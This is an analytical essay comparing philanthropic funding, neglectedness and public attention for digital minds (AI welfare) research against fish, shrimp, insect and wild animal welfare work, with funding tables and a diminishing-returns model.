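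Freitas-Groff called his strategy "hits-based", meaning that the consortium would try many approaches and see which succeeded. He was also most enthusiastic about work that looked good under a variety of worldviews. These preferences partly conflict. A funder seeking rare, large successes should be willing to back an experiment that matters only if one disputed theory of consciousness is true, while a funder who wants work that many worldviews support will lean towards general understanding and training more people. Longview's call put field-building first, which suggests that the second preference had at least as much influence as the first.

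The announcement did not compare digital minds with animals. In September 2025 Vasco Grilo asked Freitas-Groff what he thought of a post on whether helping soil animals would remain far more cost-effective than helping digital minds for decades. The question was reasonable because the announcement's case rested on neglect. Even if digital minds deserved much more money than they were getting, shrimp or soil animals could still have a stronger claim to additional funding.

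### What the consortium funded

The consortium has not published a list of winners or the total it awarded. After the call closed, Longview started a Digital Sentience Fund and told potential donors that about $2.5 million of vetted proposals the consortium had not funded were ready to begin, according to a copy of its appeal on Granted AI. That amount would pay ten researchers for two years at the consortium's top stipend.

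Longview's appeal included research by neuroscientists and machine learning researchers on whether AI systems meet proposed indicators of consciousness, but much of the work was not sentience research. It included mentorship schemes, in which fellows spend three to twelve months with an established researcher, and support for someone planning a new AI welfare organisation. Longview also wanted to pay for book tours, surveys that test public messages, and early work on a new think tank. It did not divide the $2.5 million between these purposes.

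Longview was raising money when it gave this figure, so it had a reason to include every proposal it could defend. But the figure still qualifies Longview's claim that a shortage of people is the field's main bottleneck, because the consortium apparently found more acceptable proposals in its first call than it could fund. The field can be short of both people and money if it needs the money to train people, as was the case for much of this funding. Still, a donor who had stayed away because the field seemed too small to use a gift would have had to reconsider.

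More detail may never become public. Longview offers its digital sentience fund to people who give over $100,000 and sends its reports directly to them, according to another Longview text on Granted AI. Longview directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025, and described digital sentience as one of the emerging fields it had helped to start. That total also covers AI policy, nuclear weapons and other work, so it is a poor guide to how much went to digital minds.

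### The Navigation Fund's share moves to Astera

When the Navigation Fund handed its digital minds work to the Astera Institute, it also handed over the career fellowships, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. The amount of money transferred with the work is not public.

The transfer separated two causes that might otherwise have competed for The Navigation Fund's budget. If the fund renews its support for shrimp, insect and wild animal work beyond 2026, it won't have to cut digital minds fellowships to pay for it. McCaleb could still move money between the two institutions, so the causes may still compete for his funding.

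The change may also make future spending harder to identify. Astera structures some of its charitable spending as investments, so it could support digital minds work by buying a stake in a company, which would not appear in a list of grants. Astera also has a much larger neuroscience programme on how the brain produces conscious experience, and some projects could be classed as either neuroscience or digital minds research.

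### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic, which has named AI welfare as one of its focus areas, increased its grantmaking from about $10 million in 2024, according to Granted AI, to about $30 million in 2025. It had assets of around $200 million in July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, so its 2025 grants equaled about 15% of that amount. It expects to expand its grantmaking significantly.

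The $30 million covers several causes, and Macroscopic has not published a breakdown. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic lists its aims as AI welfare, preventing conflicts that could threaten humanity's survival, and stopping malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI. Idealist also lists animal welfare. Macroscopic's largest known grants were not for animals or AI welfare. In 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies cooperation between AI systems.

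The $1 million Macroscopic contributed to New York University's endowment is the only sum with a clear connection to AI welfare, and that endowment also supports work on animals. Counting all of Macroscopic's 2025 grants as money for digital minds would therefore be a large mistake, but so would leaving them out, because even a tenth of the total would be $3 million, more than the combined total of the consortium's unfunded proposals.

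The two Anthropic funding rounds that Macroscopic joined raised $124 million and $580 million. EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists the investors but not how much each put in. Dustin Moskovitz, Good Ventures' main donor, also invested in the first round. He and Macroscopic, one of the few dedicated funders of AI welfare, have therefore both had a financial interest in the company that has done most to bring AI welfare into AI development.

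Macroscopic has funded Eleos, which has assessed Claude models for Anthropic. Eleos's 2024 tax return lists Kyle Fish as its president, working ten hours a week, and Fish now works on AI welfare at Anthropic. An investor in Anthropic might hope for findings that make the company look conscientious, or might prefer not to learn that its products can suffer. There is no evidence that these ties have altered a result. But Eleos is supposed to provide an outside view, and that would be easier to believe if its donors had no stake in AI companies.

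### Good Ventures' reversal

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to digital minds grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. His staff had not decided where such work would fit in the organisation or whether to invite applications, and he promised to update people in the field when they had. He gave no budget and did not mention invertebrates or wild animals.

He also did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. Moskovitz's reasons for staying out may have weakened. By October 2025, Longview had taken on much of the intellectual and public work that he wanted to leave to others, and it had more good proposals than it could fund. The subject had also become more respectable. Anthropic was publishing welfare assessments of its models, and Google researchers had organised a conference on AI consciousness, so a grant would have looked less eccentric than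 in 2024. It is also possible that neither change influenced the decision.

The different treatment of digital minds and insects is a little easier to understand. Moskovitz had doubted the case for insects but not the moral importance of digital minds, so he could return to funding digital minds without changing his mind. This explanation is only an inference, and it fits wild animals less well, since many are birds and mammals whose sentience hardly anyone questions.

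Berger did not think the change was very important. Open Philanthropy was working with more donors, and he expected to be able to direct money to the most promising opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures. If he was right, the 2024 withdrawal was already having less effect on funding for digital minds research by the time Good Ventures reversed it.

In January 2026 The Digital Minds Newsletter wrote that Good Ventures "appears now open" to digital minds work. The funding opportunities that Will and colleagues listed in June 2026 included calls from Longview and the Foresight Institute but none from Coefficient Giving. By early December, Coefficient Giving had not announced a digital minds programme, and no grant under the new policy was publicly known. It may have made some under another heading, as Open Philanthropy did in Montreal. Until such grants come to light, the reversal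 can inform forecasts of the field's funding but can't be counted as money received.

### Longview's 2026 call

Longview issued a second call in mid-2026, this time under its own name. It extended the deadline from 10 to 24 July, according to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*. Future Impact Group, which runs mentorship schemes, agreed to help review applications for the career fellowships.

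Longview's terms were more generous than in 2025. Grants for applied work would typically be between $50,000 and $2 million, though Longview was willing to go outside that range. The upper figure is more than two and a half times what Eleos raised in its first year. For research fellows, the maximum university salary rose from $100,000 to $120,000 and the maximum direct stipend from $125,000 to $150,000, while the minimums stayed the same. Longview also opened the research fellowships to people trained in medicine. It allowed career fellowships to last up to a year and gave priority for them to people who could not easily do the work without its money.

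The priorities also changed. Freitas-Groff wanted more research on valence, and Longview's examples included ways to measure welfare and tests of interventions meant to improve it. A researcher might study, for instance, whether letting a model end a conversation improves its welfare and whether it creates new risks.

Freitas-Groff also wanted more work on introspection, where he had seen a lot of progress over the previous year. A model's reports about itself may only echo human text, so some experiments give it an internal state that the researcher already knows. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted concepts into Claude's internal activity and tested whether the model could distinguish them from its own ideas. If a model can do this reliably, its reports contain some information about what is happening inside it. But they don't show whether anything feels good or bad to the model, since a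 system might monitor its own states without experiencing them. Freitas-Groff hoped for a lively debate about how to interpret such results.

AI agents were acting more autonomously than in 2025, so he also became more interested in how they might trade with people or each other, and what this would mean for the agents' interests, if they have any. He put more weight on how society should respond to AI systems that might have moral status, or that people merely believe have it.

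That last point changes what counts as digital minds funding. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy justified its *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* by the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. In 2026 it added the opposite danger, that people might wrongly treat person-like systems as moral patients and suffer economic or psychological harm. It also worried that "overzealous sympathy" for AI models could block measures to reduce the risks they pose. Studying these problems would be useful even if no AI system ever feels anything. Research on how to stun shrimp has no such second use, because better stunning spares shrimp suffering only if they can feel.

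The examples under governance changed in the same way. In 2025 they included economic or political rights, while in 2026 they included outside auditors, duties to obey the law and the risk that people gradually lose control of their institutions. This may only be a change in wording, since Longview did not rule out work on rights. But the newer list would probably worry Moskovitz less, because he had feared that digital minds work would confuse the public about AI safety. In both years Longview sought applicants who understood how digital minds and AI safety affect each other.

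Longview Philanthropy wrote in 2025, and repeated in 2026, that research on which features accompany sentience, and to what extent AI systems have them, was at least an order of magnitude smaller than it should be. Longview did not explain how it had worked out the right size, so the figure is better read as a strong opinion than as a measurement. The figure also doesn't show whether the 2025 fellowships had begun to close the gap.

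Longview had not published any awards from the second call by early December 2026. Given the range of grant sizes, twenty grants could total anywhere from $1 million to $40 million. Some of the money may take a while to reach researchers, because Longview accepted fellowship applications from people who would finish their doctorates as late as September 2027.

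## How the totals compare and how neglectedness was judged

Longview's unpublished awards are the largest gap in the digital minds record. The animal records also have gaps, some of them deliberate. Rethink Priorities has written donor guides to farmed insects, farmed shrimp and wild animals, but shares the full versions only on request. Much of the important work on insects and shrimp is confidential because advocates' plans and the names of new groups are often too sensitive to publish. Donors searching public lists may therefore find very little, even where good projects exist.

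Public records still allow a rough range for each field. These are yearly rates of philanthropic spending around 2025 and 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Field | Research alone | Research plus practical work | Largest unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.6–1.2 | 1.2–21 | Fish work within general support for farm animal groups |
| Shrimp and crabs | 0.06–0.8 | 1.4–3.6 | The Navigation Fund's grant to the Shrimp Welfare Project |
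| Insects | 0.03–1.5 | 0.07–1.5 | The Navigation Fund's grant to Rethink Priorities |
| Wild animals | 0.7–4.0 | 4.0–10 | Spending by smaller groups |
| Digital minds | 0.3–5.1 | 0.3–5.1 | Awards by Longview, Macroscopic and Astera |

### Counting rules

- The low figures include only published grants and budgets, plus one small adjustment for shrimp. The high figures add estimates, and money that may partly belong in another row.
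- Grants that run for several years count in equal yearly parts. Where the funder gave no term, the low figure spreads the grant over two years and the high figure puts all of it in one.
- Money counts once, where somebody does the work. Wild Animal Initiative's payments to scientists are therefore part of its budget and not an addition to it.
- Plans don't count. This excludes Coefficient Giving's $7 million fish call and the $2.5 million of proposals that Longview's consortium left unfunded.
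- Research includes studies of sentience and welfare, and technical work on slaughter methods. Campaigns, equipment for producers and training are practical work.
- Spending by companies and governments stays out of the table.

Published grants for fish come to about $1.2 million a year, nearly half of it from Coefficient Giving's latest grant to The Center for Responsible Seafood. A top-down estimate is far higher. Farmed Animal Funders' *Aquatic animal funding recommendations* estimates that aquatic animals receive 11% of the world's farmed animal philanthropy, and Animal Charity Evaluators' *Why Wild Animals?* puts that philanthropy at $200 million a year. This implies $22 million a year for aquatic animals, or about $21 million for fish after subtracting the low figure for shrimp and crabs. General support for groups that campaign for many species probably explains much of the gap, and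 the two organisations may also define farmed animal giving differently. Neither reports how much goes to research, so the research range for fish uses only published grants.

The Shrimp Welfare Project is the main item in the shrimp total. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million a year, which the charity said was 80% to 90% of its funding, so its income was about $1.1 million to $1.25 million a year. Both the low and high estimates for shrimp are based on the assumption that The Navigation Fund has kept the charity's income at that level. The high estimate also includes the whole $1.5 million from the aquatic funding circle, although some of that paid for fish farming work in India and for state bills against octopus farming in the United States. The high estimate for research includes only three of the circle's ten grants, two for new stunners and one to Rethink Priorities, with each counted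 as a tenth of the money.

Animal Charity Evaluators' three insect grants total $130,000, and little else has a published amount and date, so the high figure is based on a headcount. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, repeats an estimate that 10 to 15 people work full-time on insect welfare, but says he doesn't know how accurate it is. Rethink Priorities once sought $920,000 to keep nine animal researchers for a year, or about $102,000 each. At that rate, 15 people would cost about $1.5 million a year.

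The same method gives the high figure for digital minds. Birnbaum estimates that the field has fewer than 50 full-time workers, who would cost at most $5.1 million. His own guess at the field's funding is "low millions". The low figure is Eleos's spending in 2024, the latest year with a public tax return. Neither headcount separates researchers from other staff, so the same high figure appears in both columns.

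The lower figure of $4.0 million combines Wild Animal Initiative's 2025 budget with two grants to New York University's wild animal programme. The upper figure of $10 million comes from Animal Charity Evaluators. A commenter on *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* thought the true figure was about $5 million.

The low figures for the four animal fields add up to about $6.7 million, more than the high figure for digital minds. Higher pay could reverse that order, since 50 people on the lowest salary Eleos advertised for a research scientist would cost about $10 million. When only research is counted, digital minds can't be reliably ranked against the animal fields.

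### What classification does to the totals

*Analysis of EA funding within Animal Welfare from 2019-2021* (2021) sorted grants from three funders by type of advocacy. Its author classified each grant by a subjective reading of its main purpose and guessed that this might make some category totals wrong by 2% to 3%. That estimate may be reasonable for hen campaigns, which funders describe clearly, but in the younger fields of animal sentience and digital minds research, a change of definition can make a total several times larger.

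Wild animal research is the clearest example of how a total depends on what counts as research. If only the money Wild Animal Initiative awarded to outside scientists in June 2026 counts, the field gets about $0.7 million a year. But the group also employs researchers who publish papers, and it mentors students and runs conference sessions. If all of that counts, the figure is $4.0 million a year, more than five times as much.

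The same problem arises with Rethink Priorities on the digital side. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 expenses of the organisation's Worldview Investigations team at $825,000. That team built the organisation's model of AI consciousness, but it also studied how to compare causes and how local effective altruism groups grow. The team wanted $2 million more for 2026, of which the post assigns $825,000 to comparing causes and only $130,000 to the policy and social implications of digital consciousness. Adding all of the team's expenses to Eleos's spending would nearly quadruple the low figure for digital minds, but much of the added money would be for work on other topics.

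Rethink Priorities' animal welfare department spent $1,595,000 in the same year, nearly twice as much. Its work covered farmed fish, shrimp, insects, wild animals, salmon welfare and egg replacements, but the accounts don't break down the spending by topic.

Endowments distort the totals differently. If New York University's $6 million endowment for its Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program were counted entirely in the year of the gift, it would more than double the high figure for digital minds, but it yields perhaps $300,000 a year.

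### Astera's neuroscience programme

These problems are small compared with Astera's planned spending. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that the institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience research, led by Doris Tsao, into how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. Spread evenly, that would be more than $60 million a year. The high figures for all five fields in the table total about $41 million.

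It could reasonably be counted as digital minds research. Judging whether an AI system feels anything is difficult mainly because scientists have no accepted theory of what produces feeling. If Tsao's group found the brain process that produces it, other researchers could look for an equivalent in a language model. Longview Philanthropy already invites neuroscientists to apply for its fellowships. Astera has also taken over The Navigation Fund's work on digital sentience, so it could connect that work with the neuroscience.

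A theory of consciousness would help people who study shrimp as much as people who study AI, so there is no good reason to add the $60 million for consciousness research to only one row. Adding it to every row would bring insects to about $61 million and digital minds to about $63 million. The differences in neglect would almost vanish, although no entomologist or AI researcher had received any of that money. A discovery about neurons also may not settle anything about computers. Two scientists could agree on which brain activity accompanies pain and still disagree about whether a program that copies its structure would feel pain.

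A workable test is to count only spending that depends on someone thinking AI systems might be moral patients. Longview's fellowships meet this test. Astera's neuroscience programme almost certainly does not, because people wanted to know how brains produce experience long before they worried about AI, so the table excludes it. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's project on whether computers can be conscious meets the test, despite its sceptical aim.

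Astera's programme should be excluded from the digital minds total, except for any money it spends on applying the findings to AI systems. Even five per cent of the programme would be $3 million a year, about what the whole digital minds field seems to receive now.

### The value of the next dollar

Estimating the value of the next dollar from these totals requires an assumption about how returns diminish. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of funding does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then achieve as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

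Let S be a field's scale, meaning the good that solving the whole problem would do. Let T be its tractability, meaning the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in money solves. Let x be current yearly spending. The good the field does is then

G(x) = S × T × ln(x) + a constant,

and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

G′(x) = S × T ÷ x.

If spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good. Neglectedness enters the formula only as 1 ÷ x.

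The midpoints of the ranges for research plus practical work are about $11 million for fish, $2.5 million for shrimp and crabs, $0.8 million for insects, $7 million for wild animals and $2.7 million for digital minds. If a donor thinks insects and digital minds are equal in scale and tractability, and good grows with the logarithm of funding, the next dollar does about 3.4 times as much good for insects as for digital minds (2.7 ÷ 0.8). Moving $100,000 from digital minds to insects would then add ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or 0.118 units of good, for insects and lose ln(2.7 ÷ 2.6), or 0.038 units, for digital minds.

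The formula also works backwards. A funder who controlled both totals would keep moving money until the next dollar did equal good in each field. At that point S × T ÷ x is the same for both, so the ratio of their spending equals the ratio of their S × T. Anyone who thinks the present split is optimal must therefore give digital minds these weights relative to each animal field:

| Compared with | Weight of digital minds at the midpoints | Weight at the extremes of the ranges |
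|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.24 | 0.01 to 4.3 |
| Shrimp and crabs | 1.1 | 0.08 to 3.6 |
| Insects | 3.4 | 0.2 to 73 |
| Wild animals | 0.39 | 0.03 to 1.3 |

The low and high estimates of the totals are so far apart that nobody can prove from the records that a funder's priorities were bad. Readers can still use the midpoints to work out what someone would have to believe to justify the split.

Farms slaughter about 440 billion shrimp a year, according to Farmed Animal Funders. Muehlhauser gave crabs a 20% chance of being conscious in the way he cared about morally, and if the same figure holds for shrimp, the expected number of conscious shrimp is 88 billion. For AI, most of the experts in a survey described by The Digital Minds Newsletter gave at least a 4.5% chance that a conscious system existed in 2025. At 4.5%, and with equal tractability, a weight of 1.1 requires that AI systems, if they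 are conscious, have as much welfare at stake each year as about 2.1 trillion shrimp. That would take about two billion systems if each mattered as much as a thousand shrimp.

Nobody knows how to count the AI systems that might be digital minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimated their numbers over the coming decades in two ways, by predicting adoption for each use and by projecting the production and efficiency of AI chips. He counted systems with visible traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral concern. A donor still has to decide whether to count models, conversations or machines, and multiply Shiller's numbers by the chance that a candidate feels anything.

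Most people who give digital minds a high priority are thinking about the future, when the numbers would be very different. Birnbaum reports that a surprising number of surveyed experts thought digital minds could have as much welfare as a trillion humans within ten years of the first one, though he suspects that people who already take the subject seriously are over-represented among such experts. If welfare on that scale is plausible, matching shrimp funding would be far too little for digital minds, unless present work has hardly any influence on the outcome.

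Birnbaum thinks this may be the case. He went to Eleos's 2025 conference expecting digital minds to be a leading cause and came away thinking that "our current levers may be weaker" than he had supposed. Researchers have no reliable sign of consciousness, so they can't tell whether an intervention helps. Findings about today's systems may not apply to later ones, and a capable, well-behaved AI might eventually do the research better. But he notes that people will have to trust such an AI's answer, and they may need to have done much of the work themselves to do so. He also thinks developers may have more power to shape what an AI system experiences than farmers have over what an animal experiences. A donor who accepts the trillion figure and one who rejects it could reach similar values of S × T (scale times tractability) if the donor who accepts it thinks the work is much less tractable.

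### Where the formula breaks down

Logarithmic returns can't hold in an almost empty field. As existing funding approaches zero, the formula implies that the value of the next dollar grows without limit, but in practice that dollar might achieve very little on its own. Rethink Priorities points out that in many of the countries that produce the most shrimp and insects, somebody has to find founders and start an organisation before any advocacy can begin.

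One way to correct for this is to add a fixed sum k for these start-up needs, so that the next dollar is worth S × T ÷ (x + k). With k at $1 million, the advantage of insects over digital minds falls from 3.4 to about 2.1, while the comparison between fish and wild animals hardly changes because both fields are well past the start-up stage. The simple formula therefore exaggerates neglect most in the fields that look most neglected.

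The five wild animal groups estimated how much more money they could use in 2027, counting only work at least 75% as cost-effective as their best programme. Their estimates therefore give some evidence of how fast returns fall. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar becomes 75% as cost-effective as it is now once spending has grown by a third. For a field of $4 million to $10 million, that is another $1.3 million to $3.3 million. The groups' lower estimate was $3.16 million and their higher one was $8.23 million. Either returns in this field fall more slowly than logarithmically, or the groups were optimistic about their own work. A commenter who knew global health charities thought few organisations could sensibly grow to more than two or three times their size in a year, which fits the lower estimate better than the higher one.

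In the formula, x is all donors' combined spending. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* therefore advises donors to find the area that the whole movement most underfunds by their own values, and to give only there. Its author would give the largest share of the movement's resources to protecting the long-run future, but a small donor who splits their own money in the ideal proportions for the whole movement ignores what large donors have already funded. For the same reason, a funder's grants are weak evidence of its values. Macroscopic could think shrimp matter more than AI systems and still fund only AI welfare if it expected others to fund shrimp welfare.

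### How funders described neglect

Those making the case for digital minds research have mostly judged its neglectedness by how few people work on it. In early 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* that it knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" working on the most important questions. Freitas-Groff gave a similar estimate in May 2025, and Birnbaum put the number at under 50 in January 2026. Eleos began work and Longview held its first funding round during those two years, so either the field grew little despite the new money or these were rough guesses. It is also unclear who should be counted, since about 150 people attended the Eleos conference and 80,000 Hours noted that many academic fields study related questions.

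Even an exact headcount would omit what each worker costs. If L is the number of workers and c the yearly cost of each, then x = L × c, and the next dollar is worth S × T ÷ (L × c). If Birnbaum's figures are right, digital minds has roughly three to five times as many workers as insect welfare. If each also costs twice as much, it has six to ten times the money. Both fields look tiny by headcount, so a donor who compared only headcounts would miss the size of this funding gap.

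Longview's claim that research on the features of sentience in AI is at least "an order of magnitude smaller than it ought to be" is closer to an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of its ideal budget as it would if the field had its full ideal budget. But the ideal budget depends on what else the money could do, so a funder with better alternatives should want a smaller digital minds field. If insect research is also a tenth of its ideal size, the shortfalls give no reason to prefer either field. Longview has published no such estimate for animals.

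Fischer and colleagues used another measure of neglectedness when they wrote that ordinary science funders would not pay for insect welfare studies. For a single grant, whether anyone else would fund the work is more informative than the field's total, because a field can have plenty of money that is unavailable to a particular project. This argument is becoming weaker for wild animal research, since *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* reports the group's first grants from foundations outside effective altruism. A lack of other funders doesn't show that a study is valuable, since many bad ideas lack them too.

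The formula doesn't account for the donor's attention, which Moskovitz thought was scarcer than money. Limited attention constrains a foundation with hundreds of millions to give away the most. A donor with $50,000 has much less reason to avoid a small field.

Small budgets can also grow suddenly. Fortune (2026) reported that newly rich AI workers were giving to farm animal causes, and quoted Bollard as saying that the younger ones will readily "just sign a million-dollar check". It traced much of the momentum to his appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2025. One such cheque would more than double the midpoint for insects and cut the value of the next dollar there by over half, compared with about 8% for fish. Any claim that a field is the most neglected therefore needs a date, since a single gift could make the claim about insects outdated.

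Unfunded proposals may be a better measure than any of these, because they show what additional money would fund. The aquatic funding circle received proposals from 18 organisations besides the ten it funded. Longview had $2.5 million of vetted projects, and Rethink Priorities said it could use another $2.185 million for animals and $2 million for its worldview team. Someone would still have to judge both kinds of proposal by the same standard. Farmed Animal Funders told Vasco Grilo that only some members of the circle had estimated cost-effectiveness, and that it doesn't prescribe a method because its members have different values.

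### Whether any funder compared the two fields

No funder appears to have published a comparison of digital minds with fish, shrimp, insects or wild animals. Animal Charity Evaluators did compare wild animals with farmed ones, citing under $10 million a year in funding for roughly 10^15 wild animals and $200 million for about 112 billion farmed animals. Longview did not compare digital minds with animals when it made its case for the field, and neither did Good Ventures when it returned to the field in 2025.

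Advocates have also tended to avoid the comparison. *Principles for AI welfare research* applies scale, neglectedness and tractability to AI welfare, but says that other subjects also deserve more attention and that it "makes no specific claims about relative priorities". Birnbaum, an individual with no grants to make, did compare the fields. He found animal welfare stronger on tractability, present scale and evidence of sentience. He thought insect welfare might have even fewer people working on it than digital minds, and he expected digital minds to gain status and money faster. He did not quantify the comparison because he thought numbers would be uninformative so early. He also noticed that people at the Eleos conference were less interested in such comparisons than he was.

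Some organisations have good reasons not to compare the two fields. Longview's donors come to it for advice on AI and other catastrophic risks, and a shrimp welfare charity doesn't need to rank itself against Eleos to do its work. The omission is harder to excuse in organisations that say they choose causes by comparing them. Rethink Priorities may make the comparison. Davis and colleagues listed "Should the possibility of digital sentience change everything?" among the questions it wanted to examine in 2026, and proposed to follow this work with recommendations on how to divide resources. Its advice would carry some weight, although it raises money for both fields and so has an interest in neither losing out.

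### Companies, governments and industry

AI companies, chiefly Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now pay for some of the digital minds work that philanthropists would otherwise have to fund. Anthropic has employed staff for this work, run a fellowship programme that included AI welfare, and made internal commitments about keeping promises to its models and setting aside computing power. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* reports that 22 of the 123 pages in Claude 4's model card are about possible moral patienthood.

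Neither company has published what it spends. If together they employed ten people full-time at the salaries Eleos advertised for research scientists, wages alone would total $2 million to $4.3 million a year. Adding $3 million to the $2.7 million midpoint would cut the value of the next philanthropic dollar by just over half. Part of that $3 million may already be in the table, because the estimate of 50 workers isn't broken down by employer.

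Company spending is an imperfect substitute for philanthropic spending. Company staff can examine a model's internal workings and change the product, which outsiders usually can't do, but their employer would lose money if its models turned out to have strong claims against it. If half of what they do replaces philanthropic work, the value of the next dollar falls by about a third instead. The reduction is also uneven. Tests of Anthropic's own models have become less neglected, but work on laws that would bind Anthropic and assessments by people whom no AI company pays have not.

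No public total separates spending on farmed fish welfare from the research on disease, feed and water quality that companies and governments fund. A vaccine may spare fish a painful illness even if the farmer buys it only to keep the stock alive. Producers lose money when disease kills fish, so they have their own reasons to prevent it, but much weaker reasons to make slaughter painless. Under the broader definition of neglectedness, fish health therefore looks much less neglected than fish slaughter, and a single figure for fish welfare hides this difference. Given this difference, Coefficient Giving's decision to fund stunning rather than vaccines makes sense.

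Two French insect firms raised $537 million in about a year, and one-thousandth of that would equal about two thirds of the midpoint estimate for the whole insect welfare field. The scarcity of welfare studies on farmed species suggests the industry has spent little on such research. Money for building farms makes the problem larger, so it counts toward scale (S), not x. Birnbaum cites a Rethink Priorities projection that the number of farmed insects could rise from 50 billion–2 trillion today to 1.8–17.3 trillion by 2033. By the upper figures, scale would grow almost ninefold, and so would the value of each extra dollar unless funding also grew.

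Money from outside a field can also increase what the field's own donors achieve. Wild Animal Initiative wants to spend $169,000 to $240,000 preparing a competition to develop birth control for rodents, which could replace poisons that kill slowly and painfully. The competition would cost another $1 million to $3 million, and the group hopes to raise most of it from pesticide makers, island conservation funders and cities with too many rats. These donors mostly want fewer rodents or more native birds, and aren't particularly interested in whether rats suffer. Their money would, strictly speaking, make rodent control less neglected, but a welfare donor who paid for the preparations could attract at least four times as much from people who would never have given to wild animal welfare.

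## Whether AI welfare draws disproportionate attention

A field can get a lot of public attention with little funding. Journalists write about conscious machines without grants, and people who will never work on shrimp or AI systems argue about both online. People who complain that AI welfare gets more than its share may be referring to this attention, which spending totals don't measure.

### Press, policy, staff and forum debates

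The Digital Minds Newsletter listed 16 articles from 2025 on AI welfare, the possibility of AI consciousness and the growth of the field, from outlets such as the BBC, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. People who work on the subject chose the articles, and nobody appears to keep a similar list for shrimp or insects. Autric's *The shrimp welfare landscape (1/2)* reports that shrimp welfare has also had some mainstream coverage, including on *The Daily Show*.

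Much of the coverage of AI consciousness does not support AI welfare. In 2025, writers often assumed that AI systems were not conscious and asked whether emotionally convincing chatbots harm their users. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026), a *Guardian* editorial called legal personhood for AI an "ill-advised debate", and the historian Yuval Harari called at Davos for a global ban on AI personhood. A count of articles would include such coverage as attention to AI welfare, even though the writers wanted the field to get less attention.

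Policymakers have shown less interest than journalists. The newsletter cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which found that, of 24 kinds of AI risk, AI welfare received the least governance coverage. Caviola and Saad wrote in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) that they knew of no government with a plan for dealing with digital minds.

Academic attention is harder to measure, as no count of papers appears to cover both fields by the same rules. The newsletter lists eight books on digital minds published, drafted or announced in 2025, though one, Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, is also about animals. Perhaps 50 people work full-time on digital minds, compared with 10 to 15 on insect welfare. The Eleos conference drew about three times as many people as work full-time on digital minds, which suggests that many people follow the subject without working on it.

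The best figures come from the EA Forum, which held a week-long debate in July 2024 on whether AI welfare should get at least 5% of effective altruism's unrestricted talent and funding. Tremlett (2024) reported 558 voters and 28 posts in *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*. Readers spent 127 hours on those posts, or 11.6% of all time spent on the forum that week. Tremlett's figures for the two weeks combined imply that the share fell to about 4% the following week. He had personally contacted the people who wrote six of the seven most popular posts, and planned to choose a less niche topic next time.

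The forum's debate on whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals than for global health drew 564 votes, almost as many as its debate on AI welfare. Both debates invited votes on a sliding scale, so the similar turnout may reflect the format more than the topics. The vote counts give no evidence that AI welfare drew attention away from animals on the forum.

### What a fair share would be

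People disagreed widely about what the 5% in the motion meant. In *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, the forum user JWS (2024) took 5% of the 8,983 people who had pledged to give part of their income to charity. That would mean about 449 people working on AI welfare, with about $50 million a year to spend. A commenter with survey data replied that many pledgers are retired or have other jobs, and estimated that 5% of the people at effective altruist organisations would be about 67.

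Sixty-seven people would be a modest increase on the present field, but $50 million would be about 18 times the midpoint estimate of its current funding. Another commenter, who thought AI welfare was important, doubted that the field could absorb that much money. JWS was happy for a few people to work on the subject, but thought its supporters had shown only that the problem might be huge, not that anyone could do much about it. Two people could therefore disagree about the motion while wanting nearly the same number of researchers.

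Whether AI welfare draws disproportionate attention also depends on what that attention is compared with. A donor might compare it with the number of beings alive now, the welfare at stake over the coming decades, the progress that money can buy, or the harm that delay would do. AI welfare looks overfunded by the first measure and badly underfunded by some versions of the second.

### The animals alive now

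About 230 billion shrimp are alive on farms at any moment, according to Autric. Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?* gives a range of 150 to 370 billion and reports that fishing crews kill 6.5 to 66 trillion wild shrimp a year. These numbers are rough, but nobody doubts that the shrimp exist. Farming is also growing, and Rethink Priorities forecast that invertebrates could make up 95% of the farmed animals slaughtered in 2033, counting only a few major groups of animals.

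Derek Shiller's median forecast for 2030 is 4.8 million digital minds. Shrimp welfare and digital minds research receive about the same amount of money, so funding per digital mind would be about 50,000 times the funding per farmed shrimp.

This ratio gives an AI system and a shrimp equal weight, though few people believe they are equally important. It also treats research as if it were care for the beings that exist at the time. Supporters of digital minds research see it as similar to pandemic preparation, which few people would judge by the number of people who are ill today. Donors who think present suffering should come first will reject that comparison. That disagreement is about values, but whether today's research will still be useful when there are many more AI systems is a question of fact.

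### Grilo's comparison with soil animals

During the 2024 debate, one commenter was surprised that nobody had tried to estimate, even roughly, how AI welfare work compared with work on factory farming. Vasco Grilo later made a numerical comparison, but with soil animals instead of farmed ones. He concluded that, for at least the next few decades, the best ways of helping soil animals would remain much more cost-effective than the best ways of helping digital minds.

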